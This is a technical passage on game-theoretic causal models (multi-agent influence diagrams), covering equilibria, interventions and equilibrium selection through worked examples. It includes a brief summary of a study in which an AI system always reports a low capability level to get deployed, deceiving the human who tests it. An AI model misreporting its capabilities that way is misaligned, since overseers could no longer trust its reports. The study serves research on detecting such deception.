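- **Alice's poisoning decision** depends on both later rules, since both affect her payoff and she has observed neither action.

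The relevance graph has three arrows: from the call to the patio, from the call to the poisoning, and from the patio to the poisoning. It has no cycle, even though Bob cannot see what Alice did and Alice cannot see the tree's condition.

### Solving one decision at a time

If the relevance graph has no cycles, at least one decision depends on no other. The analyst finds the best rule for that decision and fixes it, which turns the decision into a chance variable. Some other decision now depends only on rules already fixed, and the analyst solves that one next. This procedure extends backward induction, the usual method for games in which everyone sees everything, to some games with hidden information.

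The tree example illustrates this with invented numbers. Poison raises the probability of sickness from 0.2 to 0.8. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if nobody treats it and 0.4 if the doctor does, and a healthy tree survives. A living tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor costs 3. Alice gains 5 from a patio if the tree dies and loses 2 if it lives, and poisoning costs her 0.3.

1. If the tree is sick, Bob expects 10 × 0.6 − 3 = 3 from calling the doctor and 10 × 0.1 = 1 from not calling. If it is healthy, he expects 7 and 10. He therefore calls only if the tree is sick.
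2. Given this rule, a visit tells Alice that the tree is sick and will die with probability 0.4. Building earns her 5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the doctor stays away, the tree is healthy and building would lose 2. She therefore builds only if the doctor comes.
3. If Alice poisons the tree, the doctor comes with probability 0.8, and she expects 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34. Otherwise she expects 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. She poisons the tree.

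The graph also shows who would change their rules if an outsider intervened. If someone prevents Alice from poisoning the tree, the doctor comes 20% of the time instead of 80%, but Bob's rule and Alice's rule for the patio stay the same. If a ban on tree doctors instead changes Bob's rule so that he never calls, a poisoned tree dies with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and building after poisoning earns 3.04. Alice then no longer waits for a visit and builds whenever she has poisoned the tree.

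While the analyst solves one decision, the unsolved ones still need rules. Koller and Milch start every decision with an arbitrary rule that gives each action a positive probability. They prove that decisions that are individually irrelevant to the one being solved are also irrelevant together, so the choice of starting rules makes no difference.

A second worry is that an agent with several decisions might gain by changing more than one rule at once. This can happen when an agent forgets, like the one that turns left or right twice without remembering its first turn. Suppose it gets 2 for going left both times, 1 for going right both times, and 0 otherwise. If it always goes right, changing either turn alone lowers its payoff to 0, but changing both raises it to 2. An agent with perfect recall can work out the best second turn after each first turn, then choose its first turn accordingly.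 Koller and Milch prove that their method always produces a Nash equilibrium under perfect recall.

Even without cycles, ties can leave more than one equilibrium. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, one warehouse robot works quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees the speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages, which can get in the first robot's way. The second robot's expected utility from patrolling is 5 at either speed. Not patrolling gives it 4 after quick work and 6 after slow work, so it patrols only after quick work. The first robot's expected utility is then 2 at either speed. Trembling-hand perfection breaks this tie by allowing for occasional errors by the second robot. With those errors, quick work gives the first robot slightly more than 2 and slow work slightly less, so it works quickly.

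### Solving groups of decisions together

The original job market and the warehouse game have cycles, so no decision can come first. The analyst therefore groups mutually dependent decisions, putting two decisions in the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. Arrows between groups cannot form a cycle, because the groups on that cycle would have been a single group. The analyst can then solve the groups in order, treating each as a small game and passing it to an ordinary game solver.

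Solving one group at a time saves no work in the job market and the warehouse game, because each is a single group. It also doesn't solve the problem of equilibrium selection. If a group has several equilibria, the solver has to pick one, and the choice can change the next group's game. Guidance that removed a cycle would make the analyst's task easier, and Liu and colleagues claim that guiding a single agent has this advantage.

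The savings are large in Koller and Milch's road game. Each owner's decision depends on the plots across the road and directly to the south. It doesn't depend on the plot to the north, because the owner can see what stands there, and the northern neighbour's private information has no effect on the owner's payoff. The groups are therefore pairs of facing plots, and the analyst starts with the southernmost pair.

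The tree for one pair covers six variables: two decisions, two pieces of private information and two plots to the north. With three options per variable, it has at most 3⁶ = 729 leaves. The 34-agent game becomes 17 such trees instead of one very large one. Koller and Milch measured a running time of an hour and 21 minutes for this game, or just under five minutes per pair. They found that running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

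The road suits the method unusually well because its groups stay small however long the road gets. If every decision depends on every other, the solver still has to handle the full tree. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) describe the method as using only the coarse structure of a diagram. Their own algorithm also uses the structure inside a group. It starts from an altered game that is trivial to solve and follows the equilibrium while gradually undoing the alteration. They report that it solves much larger MAIDs than earlier methods could. They also prove that finding any equilibrium beyond a single trivial one is NP-hard in such games, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

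### Subgames and empty threats

In a game tree, a subgame starts at one node, includes everything after it, and does not cut through any information set. Hammond and colleagues introduced the corresponding idea for MAIDs in their 2021 paper. A set of variables forms a subgame if it meets two conditions:

- For every decision in the set, it also contains every variable relevant to that decision. This includes chance and utility variables, to which the same test applies with the new parent attached to them.
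- If a path of arrows leads from one variable in the set to another, it contains every variable on the path.

The variables outside the set take fixed values, and each combination of those values that affects the variables inside it gives a separate subgame. A policy profile is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that some policy profile could reach.

In their example, two self-driving taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but taxis at the same hotel compete for guests. In one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to go to the expensive hotel whatever the first does, so the first goes to the cheap one. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would get a payoff of 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one. The second taxi's threat to go to the expensive hotel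 anyway is therefore not credible, and the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Only one of the game's three equilibria without randomisation is subgame-perfect.

The second taxi sees everything that has happened, so the tree and the diagram have the same subgames. The subgames can differ when an agent doesn't know something that also doesn't matter to it, such as the worker's temperament in the job-market variant. Temperament has no effect on the firm's payoff. The diagram shows this as a missing arrow, but in the tree it shows only in the numbers at the leaves, which play no part in defining a tree's subgames. Hammond and colleagues find three proper subgames in this diagram, while the tree has none. The smallest contains just the firm's decision and payoff, with the worker's education fixed.

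The diagram's extra subgames rule out an equilibrium that is subgame-perfect in the tree, in which the firm rejects everyone, nobody studies and both sides get 0. In the equilibrium that remains, everyone studies and the firm hires them, so the worker gets 7/2 on average and the firm gets 3. Someone measuring the effect of guiding the worker would then have one baseline instead of two.

A subgame in a diagram can also leave out later moves, which is impossible in a tree. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent can find its best rule without knowing the second agent's rule. The first agent's decision can therefore form a subgame that leaves out the second agent's decision. The game's diagram has four proper subgames, and its tree again has none.

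Strategic relevance, like discarding empty threats, assumes that agents would choose well even in situations that never arise. Hammond and colleagues also give a test for agents that merely play best responses to one another. Under that weaker assumption, a decision can also depend on any rule that affects what the agent observes. In the job-market variant, the worker's rule determines whether the firm ever meets a graduate, so the firm's decision depends on that rule and the cycle returns. The weaker assumption may better fit agents that learn by trial and error, since a firm that never meets a graduate can't learn from rewards that it should hire one.

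## Intervening before or after the other agents choose

The relevance graph shows which agents have a reason to change their rules when an operator changes someone else's, but they can respond only if they learn of the change before settling on a rule. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish pre-policy interventions, which agents know about before they choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which come after they have chosen. The same change to the same agent can have very different effects in the two cases.

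Predicting those effects takes more than an ordinary MAID. The arrows have to represent causes, and the diagram has to show how the agents choose their decision rules.

### What a causal game adds

An ordinary MAID only has to give the right probabilities. In the warehouse network, the arrow between the season and the orders could run either way, because P(s) P(o | s) and P(o) P(s | o) are the same joint distribution and so give the same predictions from observations. But if somebody makes orders heavy by diverting them from another depot, the reversed version implies that the holiday season becomes more likely, and it puts the probability of overtime at 0.82 instead of the correct 0.70. A MAID can have reversed arrows like this between chance variables and still have the correct equilibria.

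A causal game is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the agents adopt. If somebody fixes the value of one variable in that network, every other variable keeps the same distribution given its parents.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrate the difference with a country that tries to deter an attack. Its forces are strong or weak with equal probability, and it sends either an explicit or a vague warning. In the equilibrium they examine, the country sends an explicit warning only if it is strong, and the adversary attacks only if the country is weak, whichever warning it receives. The country's payoff is 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is weak and attacked. An observer who sees an explicit warning can infer that the country is strong and expect a payoff of 1. If allies force the country to send an explicit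 warning regardless of its strength, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The adversary keeps its old rule in this calculation, so the intervention is post-policy. Vonk and colleagues note that pre-policy interventions need a more refined diagram, but leave them aside because they see no further consequences for putting the models into practice.

### The mechanised diagram

In a causal model without agents, changing one variable's conditional distribution leaves the others unchanged. This may not hold in a game, where an agent may change its decision rule because the payoffs, the odds or another agent's rule have changed. A MAID doesn't show these dependencies, so the analyst solves the game separately and then puts the resulting rules into the diagram.

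Hammond and colleagues add the dependencies to the diagram by giving every variable one more parent, called a mechanism variable. For a decision D, this parent is Π_D, which holds the decision rule. For a chance or utility variable V, it is Θ_V, which holds the parameters of V's distribution. The extra parent R in the test for strategic relevance was a decision's mechanism variable. Arrows between the mechanism variables show what each agent's choice of decision rule depends on. Hammond and colleagues call the result a mechanised MAID.

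For the job market, the mechanised diagram has ten variables. If both agents play best responses, the new parents are connected as follows:

| Variable | New parent | Arrows into the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament T | Θ_T | none |
| Education E | Π_E | from Π_J, Θ_W and Θ_T |
| Job offer J | Π_J | from Π_E, Θ_F and Θ_T |
| Worker's payoff W | Θ_W | none |
| Firm's payoff F | Θ_F | none |

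The worker's rule responds to the firm's rule and to the worker's own payoffs. The firm's payoffs affect the worker's rule only through the firm's rule, Π_J, because a worker who knows that rule doesn't also need to know the firm's payoffs. The firm's rule also responds to Θ_T, because the share of hard-working people in the population affects what the firm can infer from a degree.

The arrow from Θ_T to the worker's rule is less obvious, since workers know their own temperament. It exists because a best response can prescribe anything in situations that never arise. If nobody is lazy, any rule for lazy workers counts as a best response. The arrow disappears under the stricter definition of strategic relevance, which requires sensible choices even in those situations.

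Π_E and Π_J have edges to each other, forming the same cycle as in the relevance graph. The graph over the original five variables still has no cycles.

### Rationality relations

The arrows show what a rule responds to but not how. For that, the analyst needs an assumption about how each agent chooses, which Hammond and colleagues call a rationality relation. Given the values of all the mechanisms that point to Π_D, the relation r_D lists the decision rules that the agent might adopt. The usual assumption is best response:

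π_D is in r_D if and only if π_D maximises the agent's expected payoff, given all other rules and parameters

In the job market, the firm can either make an offer or reject the applicant when exactly a third of the applicants are hard-working, and it can do anything with applicants it never meets. A relation can represent this because it allows one or more rules for each situation, whereas a function allows exactly one.

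A policy profile that satisfies every agent's relation is a rational outcome. If the agents play best responses and each makes only one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe subgame-perfect play, or agents that stop searching once they are within some margin ε of their best payoff. A relation can also describe unintelligent behaviour, such as every agent choosing at random.

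Since a game can have several rational outcomes, a question about it can have several answers. Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as the set

{ P^π(x after intervention I) : π is a rational outcome of the game after I }

If the intervention is post-policy, the rational outcomes are those of the original game. An analyst can then check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or in at least one, report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria. A newer formalism, *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026), makes the rule for selecting an equilibrium part of the game's definition and solves the system again after every intervention.

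Pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in the order of calculation. For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then solves it, whereas for a post-policy intervention, the analyst first solves the original game and then changes the outcome.

### Observing a degree

Hammond and colleagues apply these definitions to the job market, assuming the two temperaments are equally likely. As before, r is the probability that the firm offers a job to a graduate, and s is the probability that it offers one to a non-graduate. The worker's payoff is 5 if nobody studies, 4 if some hard-working people study, and 7/2 if everyone studies.

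Suppose an analyst learns that a worker went to university. This excludes the equilibrium in which nobody studies. If only some hard-working people study, every graduate is hard-working and gets a job, so the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1 = 4. If everyone studies, the analyst learns nothing about the worker from the degree, so the expected payoff is still 7/2.

The analyst might instead learn the worker's policy, for instance that this worker would go to university whatever their temperament. That policy occurs only in the equilibrium where everyone studies, so the answer is 7/2.

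### Forcing a degree without telling the firm

Now suppose somebody outside the game sends the worker to university, and the firm doesn't know that anyone has intervened. The firm sees the degree and applies the rule it has already chosen, as it would with any other degree. On the diagram, the intervention cuts the arrows into E from T and Π_E.

A forced degree carries no information about temperament. The worker is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the expected cost of studying is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3/2. The firm offers the graduate a job with probability r, which gives the worker an expected payoff of

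5r − 3/2

If the firm's rule comes from either of the equilibria in which people study, r is 1 and the payoff is 7/2. If it comes from the equilibrium in which nobody studies, r can be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the firm never expected to meet a graduate. The payoff can then be anywhere from −3/2 to 7/2.

The full answer is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give only −3/2, which is correct if the firm rejects every graduate, and 7/2, which is correct if it hires every graduate. But the firm can also hire with any probability in between in the equilibria they list, and their definition of an answer includes every equilibrium.

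The stricter kinds of equilibrium do not narrow the interval. Subgame perfection excludes nothing, because the two decisions depend on each other and no smaller subgame contains either of them. Trembling-hand perfection requires the firm's rule to make sense if workers occasionally study by mistake, but it does not specify which workers do so more often. If lazy workers study by mistake twice as often as hard-working ones, a third of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent and any value of r is a best response.

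If the authorities announce the compulsion before the firm sets its rule, the uncertainty disappears. The firm knows that graduates are a cross-section of the population, half of them hard-working, so it hires them all. The worker's expected payoff is exactly 7/2.

### Announcing a lottery

Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention is a lottery that sends the worker to university with probability 1/2, whatever their temperament. The firm learns of the lottery before it sets its rule. On the mechanised diagram, the intervention fixes the worker's policy, Π_E, and cuts the arrows into it. The arrow from Π_E to the firm's policy, Π_J, remains, so the firm responds.

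Under the lottery, half of the graduates are hard-working, and so are half of the non-graduates. The firm expects 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 1/2 from an offer and −1/2 from a rejection, with or without a degree, so it offers everyone a job. The worker always gets the 5 for the job, and half the time pays an average of 3/2 for studying:

5 − 0.5 × 3/2 = 17/4

This is the only answer, even though the original game has several equilibria. It is less than the worker gets in the equilibrium where nobody studies and more than the worker gets in the other two.

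The lottery policy is not part of any equilibrium of the original game. It requires both hard-working and lazy workers to randomise, but they are willing to do so at different values of r − s (0.2 and 0.4), so no rule the firm adopts makes both willing. Conditioning on the lottery policy, as if the worker had chosen it freely, therefore leaves no equilibria from which to compute an answer, whereas intervening on the policy gives 17/4. An intervention can thus introduce behaviour that does not occur in any equilibrium of the original game.

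If the authorities run the lottery in secret, the firm keeps its old rule. The worker's expected payoff is then 0.5 × (5r − 3/2) + 0.5 × 5s = 2.5(r + s) − 0.75, which again depends on the equilibrium that produced the rule:

| Equilibrium behind the firm's rule | r | s | Secretly forced degree | Secret lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 0 to 1 | 1 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| Some study | 1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
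| Everyone studies | 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.75 to 3.25 |

For both interventions, the worker does at least as well with an announcement as without one. Under other policies, the worker does worse with an announcement. Suppose an outsider makes the worker study if lazy and not study if hard-working. If the firm knows this, it rejects every graduate and hires everyone else, so a lazy worker gets −2 and a hard-working one gets 5, an average of 1.5. If the firm doesn't know, and keeps its rule from the equilibrium in which some people study, it hires every graduate and 80% of non-graduates. A lazy worker then gets 3 and a hard-working one gets 4, an average of 3.5.

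In all these examples, the worker moves first and the firm second. Pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the firm knows when it sets its rule, not in the order of moves. For a single decision-maker with sufficient recall, replacing a variable's distribution is essentially equivalent to replacing its mechanism. With several agents, the two can differ as much as the secret and public lotteries do.

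Hammond and colleagues also apply the pre-policy case to a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Insurers would know about the ban before setting their prices, so the analyst has to recompute the equilibrium under the ban. In the model, two insurers each pay £206 to supply a policy that customers value at £296. Switching costs a savvy customer £38, and the other 28% of customers never switch. Without the ban, insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244, the highest price at which savvy customers stay. With the ban, Hammond and colleagues report prices of £288 and £250, which leave the average customer worse off.

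However, those two prices are not an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, savvy customers of the more expensive insurer are indifferent between staying and switching, so whichever insurer they choose, the other can win them by cutting its price by £1. The example illustrates well why firms' responses matter, but it is weak evidence about how the ban would affect prices.

Liu and colleagues name their method after the pre-policy intervention, which they call a "pre-strategy intervention". They use it to steer learning agents towards a desired outcome, whereas Hammond and colleagues use it to analyse games.

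### Committing one agent openly or in secret

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a game in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The game has a single equilibrium, so it shows the effect of information without the complication of equilibrium selection. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
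|---|---|---|
| **Leader: top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to top is left, so the only equilibrium gives the leader 2. If an intervention commits the leader to bottom and the follower knows this before choosing, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. Both are better off, even though bottom would be worse for the leader if the follower's choice stayed the same.

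The leader can do even better by committing to a randomised policy. If the leader plays top with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it is willing to play right as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader's payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. This is 3.5 at p = 1/2 and reaches its maximum of about 3.67 at p = 2/3, if the follower, who is then indifferent, chooses right.

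If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still plays left. Mishra and colleagues state that the leader then gets 2, but their payoff table gives 1 for bottom and left. So the commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3 if the follower knows about it and lowers it to 1 if not. An operator who guides one member of a team faces the same issue, since the guidance may help only if the other members adapt to it.

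### Four primitive interventions

Hammond and colleagues' two categories cover interventions that every agent knows about and interventions that no agent knows about. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to cases in between. For example, a worker might have another job offer the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota the worker doesn't know about.

They start by breaking interventions down into four basic operations:

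1. Fix a variable of the original diagram, by replacing its distribution with a new one that may have different parents. Forcing the worker to go to university is an example.
2. Fix a mechanism variable, by replacing the parameters of a chance or utility variable or the way an agent chooses its rule. The lottery is an example, and so are taxes and rewards that change an agent's payoffs.
3. Add a new variable, with its own distribution and with arrows to and from existing variables.
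4. Remove a variable, together with its arrows.

The first operation is the same as removing a variable and adding a new version of it, but Mishra and colleagues include it for convenience. The order of operations matters because, if one intervention sets a variable to a and another sets it to b, the later one determines its value.

Mishra and colleagues prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that each operation is a causal intervention, which turns the set of distributions that the agents' rational behaviour could produce into another such set. Completeness means that a sequence of these operations can reproduce any causal intervention. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations. An analyst therefore never needs a fifth operation, but the theorem doesn't help to find a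 short sequence or one that an outsider could carry out in practice.

Operations on the original diagram can also change which rules depend on which, so the analyst has to repeat the relevance test after each one. When university is compulsory, temperament no longer affects education, so the degree tells the firm nothing about temperament. The firm's best rule then no longer depends on the worker's, and the cycle between them disappears. Mishra and colleagues use the term "minimum intervention set" for the smallest set of variables on which an outsider must intervene to remove a particular dependence, whatever the payoffs. Intervening on education alone is enough to remove the firm's dependence on the worker.

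Deleting the arrow from E to J, which hides the degree from the firm, also breaks the cycle. With the original payoffs, the firm then expects 1/2 from an offer and −1/2 from a rejection, so it hires everyone. A degree no longer affects the chance of a job, so nobody studies, and the worker gets 5. This is the only equilibrium, whereas the original game had three kinds with different payoffs for the worker.

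An intervention can improve outcomes without breaking a cycle or reducing the game to a single equilibrium. If everyone in the town is hard-working and both sides know it, the firm hires every applicant it expects to meet. The worker may still study or not, depending on how the firm would treat applicants it does not expect, but gets a job either way. In the original game, when only some people study, the worker's chance of a job is 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.85.

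### Agents who see different interventions

Mishra and colleagues handle partial knowledge by arranging the basic operations in a sequence. They prove that, for any set of interventions and any choice of which agents see which ones, some sequence produces each agent's version of the game along the way. Operations are reversible, so the analyst can apply the changes that one agent sees, let that agent choose a policy, reverse the changes that the next agent doesn't see, and continue. The interventions are post-policy for an agent that sees none of them and pre-policy for an agent that sees all of them.

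Mishra and colleagues' algorithm solves the game at each stage, fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes, and moves to the next stage. When a stage has several equilibria, it picks one at random, so a single run gives one possible answer, while Hammond and colleagues' definition requires all of them. The calculation is intractable in general, and Mishra and colleagues demonstrate it only on small examples.

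One of these is the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve four years in total.

Suppose an outsider tells only the first prisoner that both will go free if both stay silent. In the game as this prisoner now understands it, both staying silent is also an equilibrium, because neither prisoner would gain by switching to confession. Mishra and colleagues assume that the first prisoner chooses between silence and confession with equal probability. The second prisoner still confesses. The offer therefore increases the expected total sentence, to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years.

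This result depends on what the first prisoner thinks the second one knows. If the first prisoner realised that the second had not heard the offer, the first would expect the second to confess, and would confess too. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on what agents believe about each other's knowledge, as well as on who sees the intervention.

In an ordinary MAID, all agents share correct beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, drop this assumption by giving each agent its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability level honestly. The human can see the true level, but the system mistakenly expects the human to see only its report, and to deploy it only if that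 report is low. The system therefore always reports a low level, and the human refuses to deploy it whenever the true level is high. This behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist in their extended diagrams, but they consider these equilibria unrealistic when agents' beliefs conflict. They propose limiting how many layers of beliefs about beliefs each agent has. The analyst works out best responses in the deepest layer, uses them to find the best responses in the layer above, and continues upward until every agent in the real game has a policy.

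### Learning agents may not adapt

The theory assumes that an agent who knows about an intervention takes it into account. Agents that learn by trial and error don't know about interventions in advance, and whether they adapt depends partly on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a single agent whose chosen action may not be the one carried out, for instance because somebody overrides it.

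A Q-learning agent ignores such changes. Its update uses the value of the best next action, max Q(s′, a′), even if somebody will prevent the agent from taking it. Langlois and Everitt prove that, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it converges to the values it would have learned without overrides. Its final policy is therefore the one that would be best if nobody interfered.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses a particular next action in its update instead of the best one. If that action comes from the agent's own policy, Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. If it is the action carried out, the agent accounts for overrides at later steps but still chooses its current action as though nobody will change it. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, adapt fully to overrides.

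An operator who overrides one agent during training therefore cannot assume that this agent will adjust its own policy to the override. Its teammates may adapt even if it does not, because the override changes what they observe and the rewards they receive.

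## Defining the causal effect when a game has several equilibria

The causal effect of an intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. A game can have several equilibria in either situation, so there may be several possible effects. The announced lottery in the job market is the simplest case, because only one of the two situations has several equilibria.

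| Equilibrium that the lottery replaces | Payoff without the lottery | Payoff with the lottery | Effect on the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 5 | 17/4 | −3/4 |
| Some study | 4 | 17/4 | +1/4 |
| Everyone studies | 7/2 | 17/4 | +3/4 |

Whether the lottery helps the worker therefore depends on what would have happened without it, which the rules of the game do not settle.

If both worlds have several equilibria, the analyst also has to choose which ones to compare. Suppose everyone in the town became hard-working. The worker would then get 5 if nobody studied and 4 if everyone did. The change could range from a loss of 1 (from 5 to 4) to a gain of 3/2 (from 7/2 to 5), depending on which pair of equilibria the analyst compares.

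Hammond and colleagues face this matching problem when they define counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, given what is known to have happened. After a post-policy intervention, the agents keep their policies, so each equilibrium is compared with itself. For a pre-policy intervention, they describe two principles. Under the "simplicity principle", the analyst solves the new game without considering which equilibrium the agents played before. Under the "closest possible world principle", the analyst keeps every decision rule that the intervention cannot affect and recomputes only the rest. They adopt the simplicity principle and give an algorithm for the other in an appendix.

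Matching makes a large difference for the secret lottery. The worker's payoff is between 1.75 and 4.25 with the lottery, depending on the firm's rule, and between 3.5 and 5 without it. The effect could be anywhere from −3.25 to +0.75 if any pair were allowed, but it is at most −0.25 if each equilibrium is compared only with itself.

This loss follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The worker was already playing a best response to the firm's rule, so a different policy cannot raise the worker's payoff while that rule stays the same. Likewise, if a team with a single shared reward is in equilibrium, guiding one member can raise the reward only if other members respond or the guidance changes the payoffs.

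### Three ways to summarise several answers

One option is to make a claim about all equilibria. Mishra and colleagues use a strict claim of this kind for the worker's chance of a job:

lowest P(job) in any equilibrium with the intervention ≥ highest P(job) in any equilibrium without it

The announced lottery passes this test, because the firm then hires everyone. It fails the corresponding test for the worker's payoff, since 17/4 is less than 5. An intervention that passes is at least as good as no intervention under any assumption about equilibrium selection. But the test is so demanding that even doing nothing fails it if the original equilibria differ, as they do here, where the chance of a job is 0.85 in one equilibrium and 1 in the others. A weaker test compares the worst equilibrium after the intervention with the worst one before it. The lottery passes that test for the worker's payoff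 too, since 17/4 is more than 7/2.

Another option is to report bounds. For the lottery these are −3/4 and +3/4, so they do not determine the sign of the effect. Bounds can still be enough to choose an intervention, as Wang (2024) shows in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*. In Wang's setting, a planner can treat some members of a network, for instance by giving them information about a loan. Each member then decides whether to take the loan, which is more attractive if neighbours take it too. The warehouse game has the same property, because company A's gain from choosing space over speed, 5q − 2, rises with B's probability q of choosing space.

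Games like this have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and Wang derives a formula for the resulting bounds on welfare that doesn't require listing every equilibrium. The planner then chooses the treatment with the highest worst-case welfare. Wang makes no assumption about which equilibrium people will reach, partly because the treatment itself might change how they select one. Earlier econometricians also criticised ad hoc selection rules for introducing errors into the analysis.

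Wang applies the method to data on microfinance in 43 Indian villages. In 16 of them, the estimates indicate that households' decisions reinforce one another. There, Wang's choice of households raises predicted welfare by 20% to 270% (116% on average) over the choice a non-governmental organisation had made. Even the lower bound on welfare under Wang's method exceeds the highest welfare under the organisation's choice or a random one, so the method passes the strict test above. These figures are predictions from an estimated model, not results of a field trial, but they suggest that an analyst can sometimes rank interventions without knowing how people select an equilibrium.

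The remaining option is to average over the equilibria, giving each a probability. If each kind of equilibrium in the job market has probability 1/3, the worker's average payoff without the lottery is 25/6, or about 4.17, and the lottery's effect is +1/12. If the equilibrium in which nobody studies has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the average is 4.375 and the effect is −1/8. The choice of probabilities therefore determines whether the lottery appears to help. Even equal probabilities involve a judgment, because they treat the equilibria in which nobody studies as one, when there are infinitely many of them that differ in how the firm would treat graduates.

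*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) formalises this option by treating the selection rule as a probability measure over decision rules. It also warns that predictions may not be well defined if the model doesn't specify beliefs for signals that occur only after a change. The job market has this problem when nobody studies, because the model doesn't determine what the firm would believe about its first graduate.

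An average over equilibria is usually not an equilibrium, as *A Predictive Theory of Games* points out. Suppose an observer gives each of the three warehouse equilibria a probability of 1/3. The observer should then expect each company to optimise space with probability (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.47. This average describes the observer's uncertainty rather than a policy that either company follows. If one company did optimise space with probability 0.47, the other would do best to optimise space every time, since 0.47 is above the threshold of 0.4.

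Despite these problems, averaging has the practical advantage of producing a single number for each intervention, which an algorithm can try to maximise. Liu and colleagues take this approach.

### Adding an input to one agent's decision

A pre-strategy intervention adds a new parent, D_pre, to one decision D of the targeted agent. The guidance function determines what the agent receives through this parent. Its inputs are everything the agent already observes at D and a guidance signal Z, which represents an additional outcome that the operator wants. Its output is a probability distribution over the possible values of the new input:

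guidance function: (parents of D, Z) → distribution over the values of D_pre

In Mishra and colleagues' list of basic operations, this is the addition of a new variable.

An extra observation cannot remove an equilibrium by itself. If company A sees a coloured light before it chooses, and nothing else about the warehouse game changes, A can ignore the light and play as it did in any of the old equilibria. This is still a best response, so each old equilibrium remains. To be useful, the guidance has to change the payoffs or make the agents more likely to reach one equilibrium than another.

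Liu and colleagues' own warehouse illustration involves a change in payoffs. They suggest that the guidance could raise the utility that company A perceives from optimising space until this becomes A's best choice. The payoff table shows how large the change must be. If A receives a bonus b for optimising space, it expects

- from space: 3 + 6q + b
- from speed: 5 + q

If b is more than 2, A does better by optimising space whatever B does. B's best response is then to do the same, so the only remaining equilibrium is for both companies to optimise space.

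If b is less than 2, there are still three equilibria, including the one in which both companies prioritise speed, but the bonus can make that equilibrium less likely. Under the policy-gradient rule described earlier, the companies end up prioritising speed if p + q, the sum of their initial probabilities of optimising space, is below 0.8. A bonus of b lowers this threshold to 0.8 − b/5. With b = 1, the threshold is 0.6, and the share of random starting points that lead to the worse equilibrium falls from 32% to 18%.

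### The probability of reaching a target

Liu and colleagues measure success by a total utility with two parts:

U_tot = U_task + U_sec

The task utility U_task measures the goal the whole team shares. Only the targeted agent receives the secondary utility U_sec, which measures the additional outcome the operator wants. In this setting, several equilibria achieve the same highest task utility, and the secondary goal determines which of them the operator prefers. The secondary goal must not conflict with the task.

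The two robots that meet in an aisle fit this description. Suppose the task utility is 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they block each other, so both keeping left is as good as both keeping right. The operator prefers left, and gives the first robot a secondary utility of 0.5 for keeping left. The total is then 1.5 if both keep left and 1 if both keep right. If they block each other, the total is 0.5 if the first robot kept left and 0 if it kept right. A target of u* = 1.5 therefore identifies the preferred equilibrium.

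Liu and colleagues state that the team reaches the preferred equilibrium when each agent maximises its own utility. The aisle is a counterexample. Both robots keeping right is still an equilibrium, because the first robot gets 1 and would get only 0.5 by switching to left alone. A secondary utility above 1 would remove this equilibrium, but the first robot would then keep left even when doing so blocked the aisle. The secondary goal helps to select an equilibrium only if it is strong enough, or if the learning process happens to favour the preferred side.

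The causal effect is the change in the probability of reaching the target:

effect = P_with(U_tot = u*) − P_without(U_tot = u*)

The probability without the intervention is an average over the equilibria σ of the original game:

P_without(U_tot = u*) = Σ P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ)

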